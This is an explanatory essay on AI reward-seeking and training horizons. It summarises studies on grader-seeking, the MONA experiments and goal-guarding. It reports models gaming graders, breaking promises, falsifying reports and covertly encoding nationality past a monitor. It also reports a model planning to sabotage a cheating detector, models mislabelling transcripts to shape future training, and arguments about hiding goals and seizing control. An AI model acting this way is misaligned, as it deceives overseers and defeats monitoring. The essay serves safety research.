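Models sometimes write about their graders, the automated processes that score their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

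A model can also act on such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers also works badly, because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 suspected one and submitted code in the style users wanted.

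Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes by training it further. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe an invented world in which OpenAI's grader rewards a harmless coding habit, such as building a list in a single line, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers to build it with a loop.
2. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers, and train a copy of the model on them.
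3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each one uses the single-line form.

The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

(rate when the grader prefers single lines) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the two rates were 90 and 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, because if they described AI models obeying graders, the copies might simply imitate those models.

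The documents describe a second authority because describing the wishes of only one caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured single-line lists, decided that the leadership must agree, and changed its style. A well-meaning model might similarly adopt the grader's habit because it assumes that users want the same thing. It can't assume this if the documents say that users want the opposite.

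To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with one version trained to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, so the check only partly succeeded. Højmark and colleagues plausibly attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader.

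They then tested four checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) from a run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so getting better at absorbing documents does not alone explain the growth. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

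One task tests honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while the leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
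|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it read any documents. Learning that the grader wanted the work finished therefore changed little, whereas learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the cheating. This is good news for a developer whose grader can recognise honesty, but it suggests that the model was honest mainly because it expected honesty to score well. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model can falsify a report to a regulator.

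Training a model to cheat also seems to make it more responsive to graders in general. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fits Redwood Research's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

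None of these experiments shows how far ahead a model looks. The documents describe what the grader rewards in the current task, and episode-bounded, discounted and cumulative reward-seekers would all prefer the style that scores well now, as would a schemer. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that checks a model at work as a grader, so a model could have a large gap without caring about the reward used in training.

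### Short-sighted training

Training can shape a model's horizon only where different horizons lead to different behaviour. If nothing done in one episode affects another, an AI that wants reward now and an AI that wants the most reward overall will both do their best in the current episode, and training will favour neither. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore warns that short-sighted training may not be enough to produce short-sighted thinking.

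In 2020, Krueger and colleagues gave agents short-sighted training, but some of the agents kept leaving reward for the next day's agent. The researchers also found that adding an outer round of selection among whole agents sometimes produced agents that acted to increase reward in later episodes. Developers do something similar when they compare several training runs and keep the best model, but they choose among far fewer candidates, and it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter. Krueger's agents were also very simple, and an agent can habitually leave reward for the next day without wanting that reward.

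Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to make training more short-sighted than usual. Instead of the return, their method credits an action only with

(immediate reward) + (approval)

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action led to. In the terms used for hedonists, each step aims only at its own reward, and the foresight comes from somebody else. The agent resembles the absorbed carpenter working from a plan that another person drew.

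They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both exactly the same rewards and changing only how far back training carried them.

In the first environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so poor programs passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. The short-sighted method led to lower measured reward but better programs. It did not encourage easy tests, because it gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success.

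In the second environment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicants' nationality, then approve or reject each one after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, and the monitor did not detect this. With the short-sighted method, the model scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

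The third was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step that doesn't do so earns −0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. A far-sighted agent uses one block to hide the hole from the camera, then pushes both in. Without discounting, pushing in the second block increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one block and finished. Cheating became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues let the agent look further ahead. But when the approval was unreliable, the agent needed to look somewhat further ahead to do the task at all.

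The cheating came back when approval depended on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking how well it did. The model being trained quickly learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the fixed copy, because the earlier step was again rewarded for its effect on the later decision.

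The method does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also stops a model from learning very good plans that its overseers would not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts until the game was over. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, because they thought developers could still catch those systems' cheating in other ways.

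These experiments are strong evidence that the training horizon changes which plans a model learns. They are weaker evidence about motives, since a model can learn to write easy tests without wanting reward, as we would expect from Turner's argument about reinforcement. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model could still make long plans because of a character it acquired in some other way, even though their method removes the training incentive for such plans.

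### Reward for which self?

A model could come to want reward beyond the episode because of how it thinks of itself. Before reinforcement learning begins, it is trained on a lot of text that refers to an AI by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Some developers also train their models to have a stable character. If such a model starts to want reward for itself, "itself" may mean every copy that shares its weights. It would then be the more ambitious kind of cumulative reward-seeker. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler to learn than one that ends with the episode.

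There is a little evidence that models think this way, though it comes from a model that researchers trained to cheat specifically so they could study cheating. When they asked it to write instructions for a tool that would detect cheating, it considered how to weaken the tool without anyone noticing, even though nobody would use the tool on it in that episode.

When episodes affect each other, training works against the goal of maximizing reward across episodes. Suppose developers use a separate episode to ask a model whether it cheated in the last one, and give it a reward of 1 for an honest report and 0 for a false one. The model did cheat, using a trick that will earn it an extra 0.2 in each of the next 1,000 episodes unless developers learn about it and fix the problem. An episode-bounded reward-seeker reports the trick. A cumulative one hides it if reporting has more than a 1 in 200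 chance of leading to a fix, because it would then expect to lose more than 1 in future reward by reporting. Hiding the trick loses reward in the current episode, so training weakens whatever led the model to hide it.

Other arrangements could produce the same conflict. When several copies of a model work on the same software and each gets a reward for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others gets less reward. Current training seems to involve few setups like this, but they may become more common as developers train AIs to work in teams.

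The model can respond to this pressure in two ways. It may come to care only about the current episode, or it may keep its wider goal but stop acting on it during training, which researchers call goal-guarding. The first change is probably easier, because the model already wants reward and only the scope of that goal has to shrink. Goal-guarding requires the model to understand how training affects it and to pass up chances to pursue its wider goal. Passing them up is harder for a cumulative reward-seeker than for an AI that wants paperclips, because chances to help another copy get reward may come up at any time in training, while paperclips are out of reach.

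Developers' inspections can have the opposite effect. An episode-bounded reward-seeker has no stake in passing them, so it may reveal itself in an honest test and developers may discard it, whereas a goal-guarding one will try to pass. Developers who keep whichever model looks best may therefore select for the more dangerous kind.

One researcher who has weighed these arguments tentatively gives the following odds for a reward-seeker in the near future:

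| Kind | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only in the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and hides this in training | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and does not hide it | 20% |

The odds apply only if the AI is a reward-seeker of one of these kinds. They rest on guesses that near-future models will not be good at goal-guarding, that their sense of self is easy to change, and that training will involve at least some interaction between episodes. Even someone who accepts the odds should not plan only for the most likely kind. In the invented case with retirement, a cumulative reward-seeker would try to seize control at odds more than a thousand times worse than an episode-bounded one would accept, so a 45 per cent chance of getting a cumulative reward-seeker accounts for most of the danger.

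### Signs that models look past the episode

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a current model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons about what happens after an episode, including how training on its present actions would change later models. For example, it might reason that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the tasks did not mention training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

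Anthropic researchers and others have seen something similar in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report models that gave transcripts false labels to influence what happened afterwards. They caution that they were deliberately searching for failures. A forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, gives a second-hand account of an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to judge whether another copy of Claude had disobeyed an instruction. The correct answer was yes, but the researchers told Claude that developers would use that answer to train future versions not to refuse. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time, and 3.3 per cent when the researchers reversed the effect on training.

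If those figures are right, they are strong evidence that a model's choices can depend on events after the episode. But Claude seems to have been protecting its successors' willingness to refuse, not their reward. Højmark and Newman likewise thought that GLM-5.3 was trying to protect goals it believed its developers shared. So there is evidence that some models care about the grader and that some care about the future, but neither is evidence that any model wants as much reward as possible for years to come. A model with both traits could come to want that, or could use its foresight to hide some other goal.

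### How a short horizon could grow

Even if training reliably produced AIs that cared only about the current episode, some could change while in use. Redwood Research worries that one copy will take up an ambitious long-term goal and pass it to others through shared memory files, messages or code. This could start by chance, or because somebody gave the copy a very ambitious task. It could also start when a copy hides a small failure and then has to hide more and more to avoid discovery.

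If one task in a million produced a copy with this goal, the chance that at least one would appear in ten million tasks would be above 99.99 per cent. But if each affected copy passed the goal to an average of 0.5 other copies, an outbreak would reach about two copies in total and die out. If the average were above one, the outbreak could keep growing. Developers can reduce this average by restricting communication between copies and by using monitors that do not share the copies' memory.

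Long-term goals have an advantage in spreading, because an agent benefits from recruiting others only if its goal extends beyond the current episode. An episode-bounded copy also has little reason to resist, since caring slightly more about later episodes barely changes what it does today, and it does not currently care what it will want tomorrow. Redwood Research points to an earlier case in which a strange trait spread between copies of a chatbot, though not as part of a plan. For a time, xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

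A reward-seeker in use may also find clear evidence that no reward is coming, which would leave its other motives to decide. How strong they must be depends on how sure it is. Suppose there is a probability e that the episode counts, and that behaving as in training would then earn a more reward than doing something else. If the AI wants only reward, it behaves as in training however small e is. If the alternative also satisfies some other desire worth b, it behaves as in training only when

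e × a > b

With a = 0.5 and e = 0.01, any desire worth more than 0.005 is enough to change the AI's behaviour. A motive too weak to notice during training could therefore determine almost all of its behaviour once it is nearly sure nobody is scoring it.

Predicting this would require knowing what the AI believes about its situation, which is hard to determine. OpenAI found that by the end of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, models sometimes reasoned about their overseers so elaborately that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in training. Redwood Research adds that an AI whose usual goal no longer makes sense might start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results.

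An AI that seeks reward only within the current episode could, on reflection, arrive at the arguments that Sidgwick and Parfit raised about people. The line between episodes depends on how developers arranged training, and it may look even more arbitrary to the AI than the line between today and tomorrow looks to a person. If this convinced the AI, it might become a cumulative reward-seeker.

The argument could also lead it to doubt the boundary between itself and others, and so to care about people. Or it might be unmoved, since it gains nothing from a wider concern by its present standard. It is unclear where current models would start. Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests it partly identifies with the single conversation rather than with all its copies.

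### An experiment that could separate the kinds

To find out how far ahead a reward-seeker looks, researchers have to make it choose between reward now and reward later. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An episode-bounded reward-seeker presses it, but a cumulative one does not, and neither does a discounted one with a discount factor above 0.1 per episode.

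Not pressing is hard to interpret, because an episode-bounded agent might also refrain. It may think that the agent in the previous episode reasoned just as it does, so its own restraint is evidence that its predecessor held back too. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if neither does, it gets 0. Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 reward from every agent after the thousandth episode. An agent that cares only about its own reward will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is one of those agents.

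The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to do something similar without showing the model a button. Researchers would again train two copies on opposite documents. Both copies would believe that the current grader is indifferent to coding style, and would differ only in which style they believed would raise scores in later episodes. Adding a small penalty for using that style in the current episode would separate patient agents from less patient ones. Suppose a style lowers the current score by 0.1 and raises the score in each of the next 20 episodes by 0.01. The total gain is 0.2, but with a discount factor of 0.9 per episode it is worth only about 0.079, which is less than the penalty.

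| What the model believes about the style | Episode-bounded | Discounted (0.9 per episode) | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the score now | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
| Makes no difference now, raises later scores | Indifferent | Uses it | Uses it |
| Costs 0.1 now, adds 0.01 in each of 20 later episodes | Avoids it | Avoids it | Uses it |

The July experiments tested only the first row.

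The documents would have to state that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style, because otherwise a model might choose the style that helps later episodes just to be useful. They would also have to specify whose scores would rise, because a model that cared only about the copy making the decision would ignore rewards for other copies, and its selfishness would look like short-sightedness. The model would also have to remember the documents, because a model that forgot them would look the same as one that did not care about later reward. In the July experiments, models often failed to recall the documents in some environments.

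A clear result would apply only to the model and tasks tested, at the time of the test. If a model's motives can change during use, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on copies that had worked for months with shared memory, and compare them with fresh copies.
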